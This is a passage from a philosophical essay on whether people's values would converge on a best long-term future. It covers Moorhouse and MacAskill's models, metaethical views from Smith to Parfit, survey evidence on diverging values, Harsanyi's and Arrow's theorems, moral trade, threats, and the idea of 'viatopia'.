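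An expressivist who accepts Sepielli's answer may have a more natural unit. On his account, how much better one future is than another corresponds to the strength of a preference, and the preferences Nadia is considering would all be her own. People can often compare the strengths of their own preferences, such as wanting a coffee and wanting to keep their job. But probably no one can feel one preference 10,000 times as strongly as another. If the strengths are instead ones Nadia plans to give her preferences, she has to decide how strong to make them, and so sets the scale herself.

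## Would reflection lead people to the same best future?

Nadia and Omar could both reflect for as long as they like and still disagree about which future is best. If what is better depends on each person's preferences, "the best future" could refer to Garden when Nadia uses the phrase and to Voyage when Omar does. Each would still have a best future to look for, but they would share one only if reflection led them to prefer the same one. Even one person can reach different preferences through reflection, depending on the order of her experiences, and Nadia and Omar also have different preferences to begin with.

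Omar and Nadia wouldn't have to agree exactly. If Omar's best future had 95% of the value of Nadia's by her standard, she would lose little by getting his instead. How closely they need to agree depends on how quickly value falls as a future departs from her ideal.

### Why near-agreement may not be enough

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that value can fall very quickly, and illustrate this with a toy model. Each future has a score between 0 and 1 on each of *n* independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, and its value is the product of those scores. If all scores are equally likely, the average score on each factor is 1/2. Because the factors are independent, the average value is 1/2ⁿ. With five factors, this is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile then has a value of only 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile has a value of 0.48.

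In this model, a best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile and has a value of about 0.64. A mostly-great future needs at least half that value, and only about 0.6% of futures reach it. One bad score is enough to ruin a future. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth has an average score of 0.73 but a value of only 0.03.

Suppose Omar controls the future and agrees with Nadia about three of the five factors. He achieves a perfect score on those three. On the other two he follows his own ideals, which could score anything between 0 and 1 by her standard. On average, she gets a quarter of the greatest possible value, and the chance that she gets at least half is about 15%.

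The model can't represent futures worse than extinction, because numbers between 0 and 1 never multiply to a negative number. Such a future is easy to imagine, for instance one that spreads animal suffering across many planets. Allowing negative scores wouldn't fix the model, because two negative scores would multiply to a positive one. A better model might multiply a future's size by its average quality and let only the quality be negative. Disagreement could then lose more value by Nadia's standard than the original model implies, because she might judge Omar's ideal future worse than nothing. The factors may also be less independent than the model assumes, since people who work to get one right may work to get the others right too.

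In addition to the model, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most plausible moral views make a mostly-great future a narrow target. On some views, value has no upper limit and grows in proportion to the resources people use well. On these views, a mostly-great future has to use most of the reachable galaxies for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. They think the best uses are probably far better than nearly all the others.

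An upper limit on value often doesn't make the target wider. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of other civilisations, humanity's contribution is so small that value still grows almost in proportion to resources. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, much depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose one happy society around a single star gets halfway to the limit on good things, and the view counts bad things separately, with an equal limit. Then one star system's worth of bad things, anywhere in a civilisation spanning billions of galaxies, takes away half of the greatest possible value.

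A wide range of futures counts as mostly great if the view subtracts bad things from good ones before applying the limit. But then adding that one happy society to a future with a million galaxies of good things and a million galaxies of equally bad things makes it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this hard to believe.

A realist can treat such an odd result as evidence that the view is false, but a subjectivist has to ask whether she minds it. If Nadia doesn't, a wide range of futures would satisfy her preferences, and she may not need Omar to agree with her. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that few readers of their essays have preferences that are so easy to satisfy, though they think most people's preferences are probably too indefinite for a value function to represent.

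### If there are moral facts

Forethought's essay on convergence asks whether most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and want to act on it, if nothing like extinction or an early irreversible decision got in the way. The essay says this is unlikely whether or not there are moral facts, but for different reasons in each case.

If there are moral facts, good arguments might lead everyone to the same beliefs, but people may not be motivated to learn those facts or act on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the correct view to strike most people as weird, even alien. Internalists think that anyone who judges an act to be right is at least somewhat motivated to do it. If they are correct, people may avoid learning moral truths that would make them act against their own interests, much as they avoid lectures about giving to charity. Externalists think that a person can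 make the judgement without being motivated at all. If they are correct, everyone might learn which future is best without trying to bring it about.

Better advice might not solve this. Someone who would accept an argument after a million years of thought may not accept it today, even if a superintelligent AI presents it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

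The prediction that the truth would be alien is the weakest part of this argument. A realist who thinks that moral facts are facts about happiness may expect the best future to contain much that people already want. MacAskill and Moorhouse also allow that, on strong forms of realism, reflection might give people the desire to promote the good. But realism doesn't guarantee that desire, so Nadia and Omar could learn the moral facts and agree about which future is best, yet still have different aims.

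### If value depends on preferences

Subjectivism ties the best future more closely to people's motives, but it makes agreement less likely. For a simple subjectivist, accurate agreement would require everyone to share her present preferences, and she has no reason to expect that. An idealising subjectivist can hope that reflection would lead everyone to the same preferences.

A single correct method of reflection would help people converge, but subjectivists have little reason to believe in one. If each person uses the method she prefers, people differ in both their starting points and their methods. Ethics and the method of reflection each involve open choices, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call "free parameters". In ethics, these include what makes a life go well, whether anything matters apart from people's lives, how to trade one good against another, and how quickly the value of having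 more of something diminishes.

Suppose Nadia and Omar agree on far more than most people do, and both become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible total of pleasure minus pain. They still have to decide what counts as pleasure, which brains or machines produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. Future minds may be capable of experiences that no human has had. If each thinks their own favourite experience is a hundred times as good as the other's for the same resources, then each will think a universe full of the other's favourite has only 1% of the value of their own ideal.

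If Parfit was right about pleasure, people can't settle which experience is best by looking for the one with the most of some common ingredient. He compared the pleasures of quenching a great thirst, listening to music, solving a problem, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy, and he found no distinctive quality that they share. A realist can still say that one of these experiences is better than another, but an antirealist holds that there is no such fact apart from someone's attitudes.

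One reply is that minds are drawn to some experiences and repelled by others, and that the strength of the attraction gives everyone a common measure. Forethought's essay points out that people value sad films and hard exercise, which they may not find attractive in this sense. Someone defending the reply could count choosing these things as a kind of attraction. But an antirealist could still care about something other than how attractive an experience is.

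People could all give the same answer even if many answers are possible. Two strangers who have to meet in Paris without arranging a place may both go to the Eiffel Tower, although the city has thousands of other places to meet. So the argument from free parameters needs a further premise, that nothing draws people strongly enough to one precise answer. Several philosophers have proposed something that might draw people that strongly.

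### Would fully rational people agree?

Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that an outcome is desirable only if all fully rational people would want it, and he was fairly optimistic that they would agree. As Sobel (1999) explains in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Smith's fully rational people have no false beliefs and know every relevant fact. They imagine their options properly, reason correctly, are not depressed or apathetic, and want their desires to form a coherent whole. None of these conditions requires them to want any particular thing, so it would be a substantial result if they all wanted the same future.

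Differences in taste don't refute Smith, because someone who likes beer and someone who likes wine can agree that each should go to the bar that serves the drink they like. But Gibbard, the expressivist, distinguishes tastes from ideals. He is willing to eat spinach if he comes to like it, but he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to enjoy cruelty. Sobel concludes that Smith needs all rational people to agree on which preferences are mere tastes and to have all the same ideals.

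If Nadia's love of Garden is a taste, she and Omar can agree that people who like gardens should live in them and people who like voyages should travel. But if it is an ideal, she wants people to live on a restored Earth even if they would rather travel through space.

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith calls his old argument that good reasoners would agree a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who have each considered the other's premises and made their own views as coherent as they can. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon bases morality on a kind of agreement between people. Smith can't say which of them reasoned from bad premises without knowing which things are desirable, but his theory defines desirable things as what good reasoners agree on. He had once suggested that bad reasoners are guilty of groupthink or arrogance, but he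 now admits that he couldn't define these faults without assuming the answer.

The blog post *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) defends Smith's original hope by comparing desires with beliefs that people can justify by thought alone, as in mathematics. People who start with very different beliefs of this kind might never agree either, however coherent their beliefs become, so doubt about agreement isn't unique to ethics. But a coherent set of mathematical beliefs can still be false, and an antirealist has no similar standard for judging a coherent set of desires.

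Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. He thinks we can rank agents by how reliably they do what they have reason to do, just as we can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts. An agent is unreliable if his own later desires may undo his work or if other people may stop him. Smith concludes that all ideal agents want everyone to be able to learn and to satisfy their desires. He concludes that they also want not to interfere with anyone who is doing so without interfering with others.

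This agreement is too limited to pick out a best future. Garden and Voyage could both be full of capable people who leave one another alone. The agreement may not even rule out future B, where people love servitude, since they could learn how to serve and then do so without interference.

A perfectly coherent Caligula is also a problem for any argument of this kind. Gibbard (1999) used him against Korsgaard's theory in *Morality as consistency in living*, but Smith's 1994 theory is especially vulnerable because it requires everyone to agree. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* uses the philosopher Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal to make the same point, that if even one fully rational person has no desire to act morally, Smith's theory gives us reason to doubt that there are any moral facts.

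According to Smith's new theory, Caligula is a bad agent because other people's resistance makes his plans fragile. But Caligula may not care how he compares with other agents. And it isn't clear why being a bad agent would mean he is mistaken about what to value, since a parasite can be bad at living off its host without making any such mistake.

Lenman argues in *Michael Smith and the Daleks* that people's moral commitments don't have to rest on an expectation that all rational agents would accept them. If he is right, Nadia can keep opposing Caligula without believing that reasoning would change his mind. But she can't then claim that the future she is looking for is also best relative to him.

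### Korsgaard and Parfit

Christine Korsgaard, a constructivist, looks for agreement in what it takes to value anything at all. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) argues that people get their reasons from how they see themselves, for example as a parent or a scientist. These roles matter, she argues, because a being who reflects before acting needs some conception of itself in order to have reasons, so anyone who values their particular roles must also value their own humanity. She also argues that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are. Someone who understands another person's plea to stop hurting them can't treat it as mere noise, and has to recognise it as a reason. She concludes that anyone who values their own humanity must value other people's too.

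Caligula can object to either step. He may value suffering directly and treat his own capacity for choice as a useful tool. Or he may value his own humanity and understand his victim's plea, but treat it only as evidence of how much she is suffering. Korsgaard needs to show that he would be contradicting himself, which is much harder than showing that he is cruel. Street, who is also a constructivist, thinks Caligula could be consistent.

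If Korsgaard's argument succeeds, Nadia and Omar would share a reason to oppose the engineers of future B, who fix their descendants' choices in advance. But respect for humanity doesn't determine how many people should exist or which experiences they should have, so Nadia and Omar could still disagree about Garden and Voyage.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that the same acts are wrong under the best versions of three rival moral theories. Under the first, people should follow the principles that everyone could rationally will; under the second, the principles that nobody could reasonably reject; and under the third, the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them. He compared the theories' supporters to people climbing the same mountain on different sides. He also believed that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew the facts, understood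 the arguments and were free from distorting influences.

Parfit's combined theory would give Nadia and Omar only limited help, because they need to know which outcomes are better before they can know which principles make things go best. They could accept the theory, agree about lying and promises, and still rank Garden and Voyage differently.

Parfit, a realist, would have said Caligula ignores the reason everyone has to prevent suffering. An antirealist will deny that such a reason exists independently of what anyone wants. Even if it does, Caligula could come to believe in it and not care. In an earlier book, which Sobel quotes, Parfit was more cautious about agreement. He thought non-religious ethics was still at a very early stage, and that nobody could yet predict whether people would all agree, as they do in mathematics.

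### Shared human nature

Perhaps Nadia doesn't need Caligula to agree with her, as long as most people aren't like him. Humans have similar brains and needs, and nearly all care about their children and dislike pain. This hope for agreement is the least threatened by Caligula, because it is a prediction about what most people would want and doesn't depend on showing that he is irrational.

MacAskill and Moorhouse object that human nature isn't specific enough to lead everyone to the same best future. It could explain why nearly everyone would prefer Garden or Voyage to Rust, the stagnant civilisation on a poisoned planet. But they compare agreement on the best experiences to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. If something did lead all humans to an answer that precise, such as very strong arguments or something in the nature of good experiences, it would probably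 lead aliens and AIs there too. So they think it is less plausible than many people assume that humans would agree with one another but not with aliens and AIs.

They also doubt that people who are similar now would stay similar. If two people start with the same views and those views drift at random, the expected distance between them grows with the square root of time, so after 100 times as long, the expected distance is 10 times as large. Future people may also be able to redesign their own minds, and could do so in very different ways.

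But reflection may draw people towards a common centre instead of sending them on a random walk. Suppose that in each round of thought a person moves a tenth of the way back towards that centre and then takes a random step of length 1. Her typical distance from the centre levels off at about 2.3 steps, however long she continues. The pull might come from the truth, if realism is correct, or from shared needs and feelings, if antirealism is, at least among people who choose to keep those needs and feelings. Whether the remaining distance matters depends on how narrow each person's target is.

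Some readers told MacAskill and Moorhouse they expected that, after reflection, they would want other people's preferences to be satisfied. That would bring people's aims closer together, even if their tastes differed. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this is a reason to expect some agreement, but compare the readers' prediction to a six-year-old's confidence that she and a classmate will be best friends forever.

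### Are people's values converging now?

Most of the evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which has run in many countries since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used it to compare countries on two scales, described in *The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries*. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from valuing economic and physical security to valuing self-expression, which includes equality and a say in public decisions. As societies industrialise and then move to a knowledge-based economy, they tend to become more secular and to value self-expression more.

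If every society is moving in the same direction, one might expect them to become more alike. Jackson and Medvedev (2024) tested this in *Worldwide divergence of values*, using the answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries, collected in seven waves between 1981 and 2022. They took 40 questions about values that appeared in every wave, put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated each country's average. They measured how far apart the averages were in each wave.

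The averages moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. Across all the questions, the standard deviation rose by only about 0.004 per wave, but on some questions the spread grew much more. It grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for whether obedience is important in children. Most of the growth came in the first five waves. Jackson and Medvedev found the same overall pattern among the 18 countries that took part in at least five waves, so changes in which countries took part don't seem to explain the growth.

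Values in some countries moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. In other countries, values moved the same way at different speeds. Between 2000 and about 2020, the average answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both places became more tolerant, but the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. So liberal values can spread around the world while countries' values grow further apart.

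Jackson and Medvedev also found that neighbouring countries had become more similar. Their study can't show whether individual people are coming to agree, because it compares national averages. They found that disagreement had grown within some countries and shrunk within others, with no general trend. They also warn that a different set of questions might give a different result.

### Does the spread of liberal values point to moral truth?

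Huemer argues that over the past few centuries, people in very different cultures have turned against slavery, torture, conquest and the subjection of women, and have come to see one another as moral equals. He thinks this change was too fast for biological evolution to explain, and that cultural explanations would need large coincidences. He concludes that people have gradually recognised that liberal values are true. If so, further reflection might lead people to more moral truths, and perhaps to the truth about the best future. Arvan (2021) sets out Huemer's argument and a reply to it in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*.

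The philosopher Nathan Cofnas replies that no coincidence is needed. In hierarchical societies, most people dislike the way the powerful treat them, so they push for better treatment out of self-interest. As societies grow richer and safer, their members find it easier to sympathise with others, which makes them more liberal still. Neither self-interest nor sympathy has to track an independent moral truth. Cofnas argues that realists and antirealists can both expect liberal values to spread, so their spread doesn't favour either view.

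Arvan agrees that Cofnas's reply works against realists who think moral facts are independent of what people want, but thinks moral facts may be facts about people's long-term interests. In that case, people who become liberal out of self-interest are discovering moral truths. Although Arvan calls this view realism, it makes moral facts depend on people's aims, so an antirealist in the sense relevant to the search could accept it.

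In 1994, Smith also took past moral arguments that ended in agreement as evidence that fully rational people would agree. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, replies that many things besides reasoning can produce agreement. Speakers can win people over with rhetoric or good looks, and listeners may be afraid to stand out. In an experiment from the 1930s, people in a dark room gave very different estimates of how a spot of light was moving, but their estimates converged once they had to give them in front of a group. Powerful groups can also impose their views. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

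Argument may still have played a part in ending slavery. But Sobel points out that Smith needs cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because of good reasoning and accurate information. The general trend doesn't distinguish those cases from ones in which people came to agree for other reasons.

### Why present trends are weak evidence

People today can agree on what to do without agreeing on what is best. Health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose, so someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfied preferences will both want to cure diseases. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect them to disagree about what to do once technology lets people pursue exactly what they value. The first might then create minds that feel constant bliss but have hardly any preferences, and the second might see little value in those minds.

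Present disagreement is also weak evidence about what people would value after long reflection. The Australians and Pakistanis surveyed answered without years of reflection or full information. Their questions were about divorce and obedience, not distant futures. Some of their differences may rest on factual beliefs that one side would give up. The growing gap between countries counts against the idea that trade and contact automatically make people agree, but it doesn't show whether reflection would.

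Moral progress is also hard to measure without a standard. Most people today approve of modern values, but they grew up with them. Someone who wants the greatest total happiness might regret that families have become smaller. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman. The same person would probably be appalled by factory farming, which did not exist in 1900 and killed more than 70 billion land animals in 2025.

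Finally, much past progress depended on people who could demand better treatment, as slaves, workers and women did. Chickens can't do this, and neither can people who will exist only if someone decides to create them. In future B, the servants could protest, but their ancestors have made sure they won't want to.

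## What can people with different ideals pursue together?

Suppose that after reflection, Nadia's best future is still Garden and Omar's is still Voyage. At most one of them can get exactly what they want. If a moral fact made one of these futures better, they could try to find out together which one it was. Without such a fact, it isn't obvious what a joint search would be for, or whether either of them may keep pushing for their own ideal.

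### Should they split the difference?

Enoch thinks people ought to handle clashes of preference differently from moral disagreements, and that this counts against views on which morality depends on us. In *shameless realism goes robust*, an interview with Marshall, he imagines two people who can afford one scoop of ice cream between them. One prefers chocolate and the other vanilla, so they should compromise, perhaps on strawberry, which both like second best. But compromise can be a mistake when people disagree about facts. Björnsson and Francén Olinder, in *Enoch’s Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, describe two people defusing a bomb. One correctly thinks they should cut the red wire, while the other wants to cut the blue one, which would kill them. The first person shouldn't agree to toss a coin.

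Moral disagreements seem more like the bomb. Suppose two researchers must choose between an experiment that causes animals serious suffering and a slightly more expensive one that doesn't. The researcher who objects to the suffering may surely insist on the second. Enoch's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When mere preferences clash, people should accept an impartial solution, and it is wrong to stand one's ground.
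2. If morality depends on our preferences or attitudes, moral conflicts are clashes of mere preferences.
3. In some moral conflicts, people may stand their ground.
4. So morality doesn't depend on our preferences or attitudes.

Enoch allows exceptions to the first premise. He also limits the third to cases where a person still holds their view after learning that others disagree, and where refusing to compromise has no seriously bad consequences.

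The first premise is a moral claim, so an error theorist can reject it along with all other moral claims. But if subjectivists and expressivists accept it, their theories about what morality is may change what they ought to do. Enoch concludes in an appendix to *How Objectivity Matters* (2010) that such theories aren't normatively neutral, though a quietist would disagree.

### Standing firm without moral facts

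Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, doubt that clashing preferences generally call for compromise. If one person would like more stars in the sky and another likes it as it is, neither has any reason to become indifferent. But people who want to spend an afternoon together should compromise over tennis or a film, because doing something together matters more to them than the choice of activity. The same can be true of moral conflicts. If two people can save a child only by agreeing on a method, and each thinks a different method is slightly better morally, they should toss a coin.

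Manne and Sobel think people may stand their ground in any kind of disagreement when it is especially important that they get their way. In one of their examples, Jack wants to add shrimp to the meals he shares with his wife, Jill. She may refuse whether she thinks eating shrimp is wrong or just finds it disgusting, because being able to veto what one eats is more important than being able to eat everything one likes. A subjectivist can accept this explanation, though Manne and Sobel admit that the simplest subjectivism may be able to account only for what is important to somebody.

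In *On Standing One's Ground*, Sinclair (2014) replies on behalf of expressivists that moral attitudes are often "serious negotiating concerns", which people endorse on reflection, would hate to lose and want others to share. Suppose two nations claim an island in the river between them, and both have built their national identity around it. Even if no fact gives either the better claim, neither has to agree to settle the dispute with a coin toss. By holding out, they may also find a solution neither had considered, such as ruling the island jointly.

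Another reply is that moral judgements already take everyone's interests into account. Björnsson and Francén Olinder suggest that moral attitudes exist to help people cooperate when their interests clash, which they can't do if people treat them as one more interest to trade off. In his review of Enoch's *Taking Morality Seriously*, Sepielli imagines two people who find a stray dog. One wants to look for its owner and the other wants to torture it. The dog is also a party to the conflict, so the impartial solution is to protect it. Enoch objects that this still treats the wish to torture the dog as a reason, though a weak one. Sepielli replies that an impartial person can give such offensive tastes no weight.

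These replies seem to show that an antirealist can sometimes refuse to compromise. But Sinclair's answer permits both nations to stand firm, and so may permit both Nadia and Omar to do the same, whereas Enoch's realist can say that only the person who is right is permitted to stand firm.

The replies also support some demands better than others. If engineers plan to make their descendants love servitude, as in future B, Nadia can point to the people they would alter, much as Sepielli points to the dog. She can also refuse to live on a starship, as Jill refuses shrimp. But if she wants everyone to live in Garden, including those who would rather travel, she is asking for control over other people's lives. Her ideal's importance to her doesn't seem enough to justify this.

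A realist isn't in a much better position. According to Manne and Sobel, it is acceptable to stand firm over facts when one is better justified than one's opponent as well as right. If, as MacAskill thinks, people have almost no idea what the best futures look like, hardly anyone meets this condition in disputes about which distant future is best.

### A combined ranking

If Nadia and Omar do compromise, they could try to combine their rankings. Harbour is again the future in which people restore the Earth and settle a few nearby worlds. Suppose they value three futures as follows, with extinction at 0.

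| Future | Nadia | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Garden | 1 | 0.4 |
| Harbour | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Voyage | 0.4 | 1 |

A coin toss between Garden and Voyage has an expected value of 0.7 for each of them. Both would prefer Harbour to the coin toss, so the toss is a poor compromise.

The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 about how such rankings can fit together. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, set out its assumptions. Each person's ranking of gambles has to meet the same conditions as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and so does the combined ranking. The remaining assumption is the Pareto principle: if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. It follows that the combined ranking orders futures by a weighted sum of the individual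 values. (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk write about what is good for each person, while Harsanyi wrote about preferences, which are what Nadia and Omar have to combine.)

Their example of Ann and Bob shows why the values add up. Each will get either a fruit they like or a coconut, which both like least. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In another, it decides which of them gets the fruit they like while the other gets a coconut. Each person has a 50% chance of a good fruit either way, so by the Pareto principle the gambles are equally good. If two coconuts have a value of 0, half the value of pleasing both people equals half the value of pleasing only Ann plus half the value of pleasing only Bob. The value of pleasing both is therefore the value of pleasing only Ann plus the value of pleasing only Bob.

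Someone who cares about equality may reject this step, because the second gamble is certain to leave one person worse off than the other. Some critics accept the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain but not when they depend on chance.

People who accept all of Harsanyi's assumptions still need to choose weights. If Nadia's values have weight *w* and Omar's have weight 1 − *w*, then Garden scores 0.4 + 0.6*w*, Voyage scores 1 − 0.6*w* and Harbour scores 0.8. Garden comes first if *w* is above two-thirds, Voyage if *w* is below one-third, and Harbour if *w* is in between. All of these combined rankings satisfy the assumptions.

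*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018) discusses a further condition that makes the weights unique. For each person, there must be a pair of gambles where that person prefers one and everyone else is indifferent. Nadia and Omar meet this condition. Omar, for example, is indifferent between Harbour for certain and an 80% chance of Voyage with extinction otherwise, while Nadia much prefers Harbour. But uniqueness only means that we could work out the weights from the combined ranking, which Nadia and Omar are still trying to find.

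Even with equal weights, the result depends on the units, as it did when Nadia averaged several moral theories. If we multiply all Omar's values by 10, Voyage scores 10.4, Harbour 8.8 and Garden 5, although his preferences haven't changed. We could fix the units by always giving each person's favourite future a value of 1, but this assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get a common scale from the principle that it doesn't matter who has which level of well-being. This works if we can compare how well off people are, but it is much less clear what would make Omar's ideal for the universe exactly as well satisfied as Nadia's.

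Someone must also decide whose values to include. The Pareto principle gives everyone a positive weight, so if the group includes Caligula, who values suffering, a future gets some credit for the suffering in it. Leaving him out seems sensible but is a moral choice, as is deciding whether to count people created to hold particular views.

### Why not just vote?

Nadia and Omar might hope to avoid choosing weights by using only the order of each person's preferences. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this has serious limits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), he wanted a procedure for combining rankings that meets five conditions:

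- It works for any rankings that people might have.
- It always produces a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the combined ranking does too.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail.
- The combined ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

For a finite group of people and more than two options, no procedure meets all five. Majority voting, for instance, fails the second. Suppose three people vote on the futures, and their rankings from best to worst are:

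1. Garden, Harbour, Voyage
2. Harbour, Voyage, Garden
3. Voyage, Garden, Harbour

Two of them prefer Garden to Harbour, two prefer Harbour to Voyage, and two prefer Voyage to Garden. The group's preferences form a cycle even though no individual's preferences do.

Voting works better if people's rankings have a common pattern. Suppose everyone puts the futures on a single scale from staying on Earth to settling the galaxies, and likes a future less the further it is from their favourite. With an odd number of voters, the majority's preferences then never form a cycle. Nadia and Omar fit this pattern, since each puts Harbour second. But Arrow required a procedure to work with any rankings because we may have to choose it before we know what people prefer, and nobody knows what people will want after long reflection.

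Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Harsanyi's weighted sum does add them, and its weights determine how much Omar has to gain to make up for a loss to Nadia. Anyone who avoids weights has to give up one of Arrow's conditions, which he called "value judgments".

Harbour is therefore the best future only by the standards of someone who accepts the weights that favour it. It may still be a fair choice, and Nadia might accept it because it has 80% of the value of Garden by her standard. A realist could also accept it as a fair way to settle a dispute. But unless she thinks the best future is the one that best satisfies people's preferences, she has no reason to think Harbour is the best, since both people may have the wrong values. If she does think this, she needs the weights to be correct, while an antirealist only needs people to accept them.

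### Dividing the galaxies

Perhaps Nadia and Omar don't need a common ranking. Ord points out in *Moral Trade* that people with different moral views can make trades that both sides think make the world better. In an example from Forethought's essay on convergence, Bob starts recycling, which Annie cares about, and in return she stops littering, which he cares about.

Groups with different ideals could gain enormously by dividing the universe between them. Suppose one group has common-sense values and would be almost completely satisfied with a utopia in the Milky Way. Another group consists of total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible. The first group could take the Milky Way and leave the other reachable galaxies to the utilitarians. If the Milky Way gives the first group 99% of the value it could ever get, that group loses 1%. If there are 20 billion reachable galaxies,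 the utilitarians lose only about one part in 20 billion. If the groups instead tossed a coin for everything, each would have a 50% chance of getting almost nothing it wanted.

The deal may be possible even if the utilitarians start with very little. The common-sense group has hardly any use for most distant galaxies, so it might trade them for something nearby or available soon. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect superintelligent AI to make contracts easier to enforce and good deals easier to find.

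But dividing up the galaxies works only if the common-sense group doesn't much mind what happens elsewhere. If Nadia's opposition to servitude is an ideal and not just a taste, she will object to it in every galaxy. Giving the engineers of future B their own galaxy would then be a loss to her, even if she never wanted to use that galaxy herself.

Trade also achieves much less if both sides value resources without limit. Suppose Nadia and Omar are the classical utilitarians of the earlier example, who each think the other's favourite experience is worth only 1% as much as their own. If each controls half the galaxies, each gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01, or about half of the greatest possible value. Exchanging galaxies can't help both of them, because whatever one gains, the other loses. If Nadia controls only 1% of the galaxies, she gets about 2% of the greatest possible value.

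They could still both gain by agreeing on a use for the galaxies. If some experience were worth 0.8 to each of them, they could start with half the galaxies each and agree to produce it everywhere. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might create minds that are both blissful and wise. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that compromises will usually be this good, because the best use of resources on each view is probably very specific. People with similar values may even gain less than people with different ones. Two believers who each want everyone to worship their own god can't combine their aims, but either might make a good deal with an environmentalist.

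If trade can't help Nadia much, she might seek power instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider someone who has a billionth of all power and expects the future to have a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if she controlled everything. If she spent her life becoming a hundred times more powerful, she might raise this to a millionth. They think she could do more good in a world where people's values converge, so she should mostly act as if she lives in one. This argument will mean little to an antirealist who is sure that values won't converge, but she can still see that one person is unlikely to gain much power.

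A realist has a further reason to want trade, because a minority that discovers the correct view can buy the resources to act on it without persuading everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse think partial agreement combined with trade is the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future if the target is narrow. But the outcome may not be fair, because it depends on who owns what at the start and what would happen without a deal. Animals and future people have nothing to trade, so they benefit only if someone with resources cares about them.

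### Threats

The conditions that make trade possible also let people profit from threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She could threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her some of his resources. Even if he complies and she keeps her word, he is worse off than if she had never existed. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the world may be far worse by his standard.

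Carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the value of the future. Suppose people use 99% of all resources exactly as Bob would like and 1% to carry out threats against what he values. If he thinks the bad uses matter as much per unit as the good ones, the future still has 98% of the greatest possible value. If he thinks they matter 50 times as much, it has only 49% and isn't mostly great, and if he thinks they matter 100 times as much, it is slightly worse than extinction.

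People with good values may be especially vulnerable to threats, because they may be less willing to make them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think preventing threats is worth considerable sacrifice, but they aren't sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that prevented them. Realists and antirealists who care about the victims should both want such a system, since the argument for it doesn't depend on whether suffering is objectively bad.

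### Agreeing on a process

Nadia and Omar might find it easier to agree on what to do next than on where to end up. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) complains that few people have asked what should follow if the development of superintelligent AI goes well. His answer is "viatopia". In a passage quoted in *why viatopia is important*, he describes it as plausibly a society with a very low risk of extinction or similar catastrophes, in which many moral views can flourish, many futures are still open, and people make major decisions thoughtfully.

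Viatopia gives both of them a chance to reach their best future, though it isn't itself anyone's best future. It also protects Nadia from her own mistakes. For example, she might come to prefer Voyage after learning more about it. A realist who doesn't know which future is best has an equally good reason to want viatopia, since it gives people time to find out.

People who are already certain have less reason to agree to viatopia. If Omar is sure about Voyage and has the power to bring it about now, he would gain nothing by waiting and could lose his chance. A realist who is sure she knows the moral truth is in the same position. Either might still accept viatopia because they value other people's freedom or fear losing a struggle for control, but someone with neither motive may refuse.

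Those who do agree still have to decide what their decision process should do. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish a process that gives people what they want from one that combines their best guesses about the right answer. If 101 people vote on which of two futures is better, and each has an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority has about a 98% chance of being right. This gives a realist a reason to trust the vote, provided that people are better than chance and don't all make the same mistakes. For a simple subjectivist, there is no shared answer to be right about, so the vote only shows what most people want. She could still use the same method to settle factual questions, such as whether digital servants are conscious.

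A bargain struck today might also take few resources to satisfy people, because they mostly want health and comfort. Once they are very rich, some may want ever more galaxies and be much harder to satisfy. At either time, a process based on majority rule could let the majority ban something that a minority values highly.

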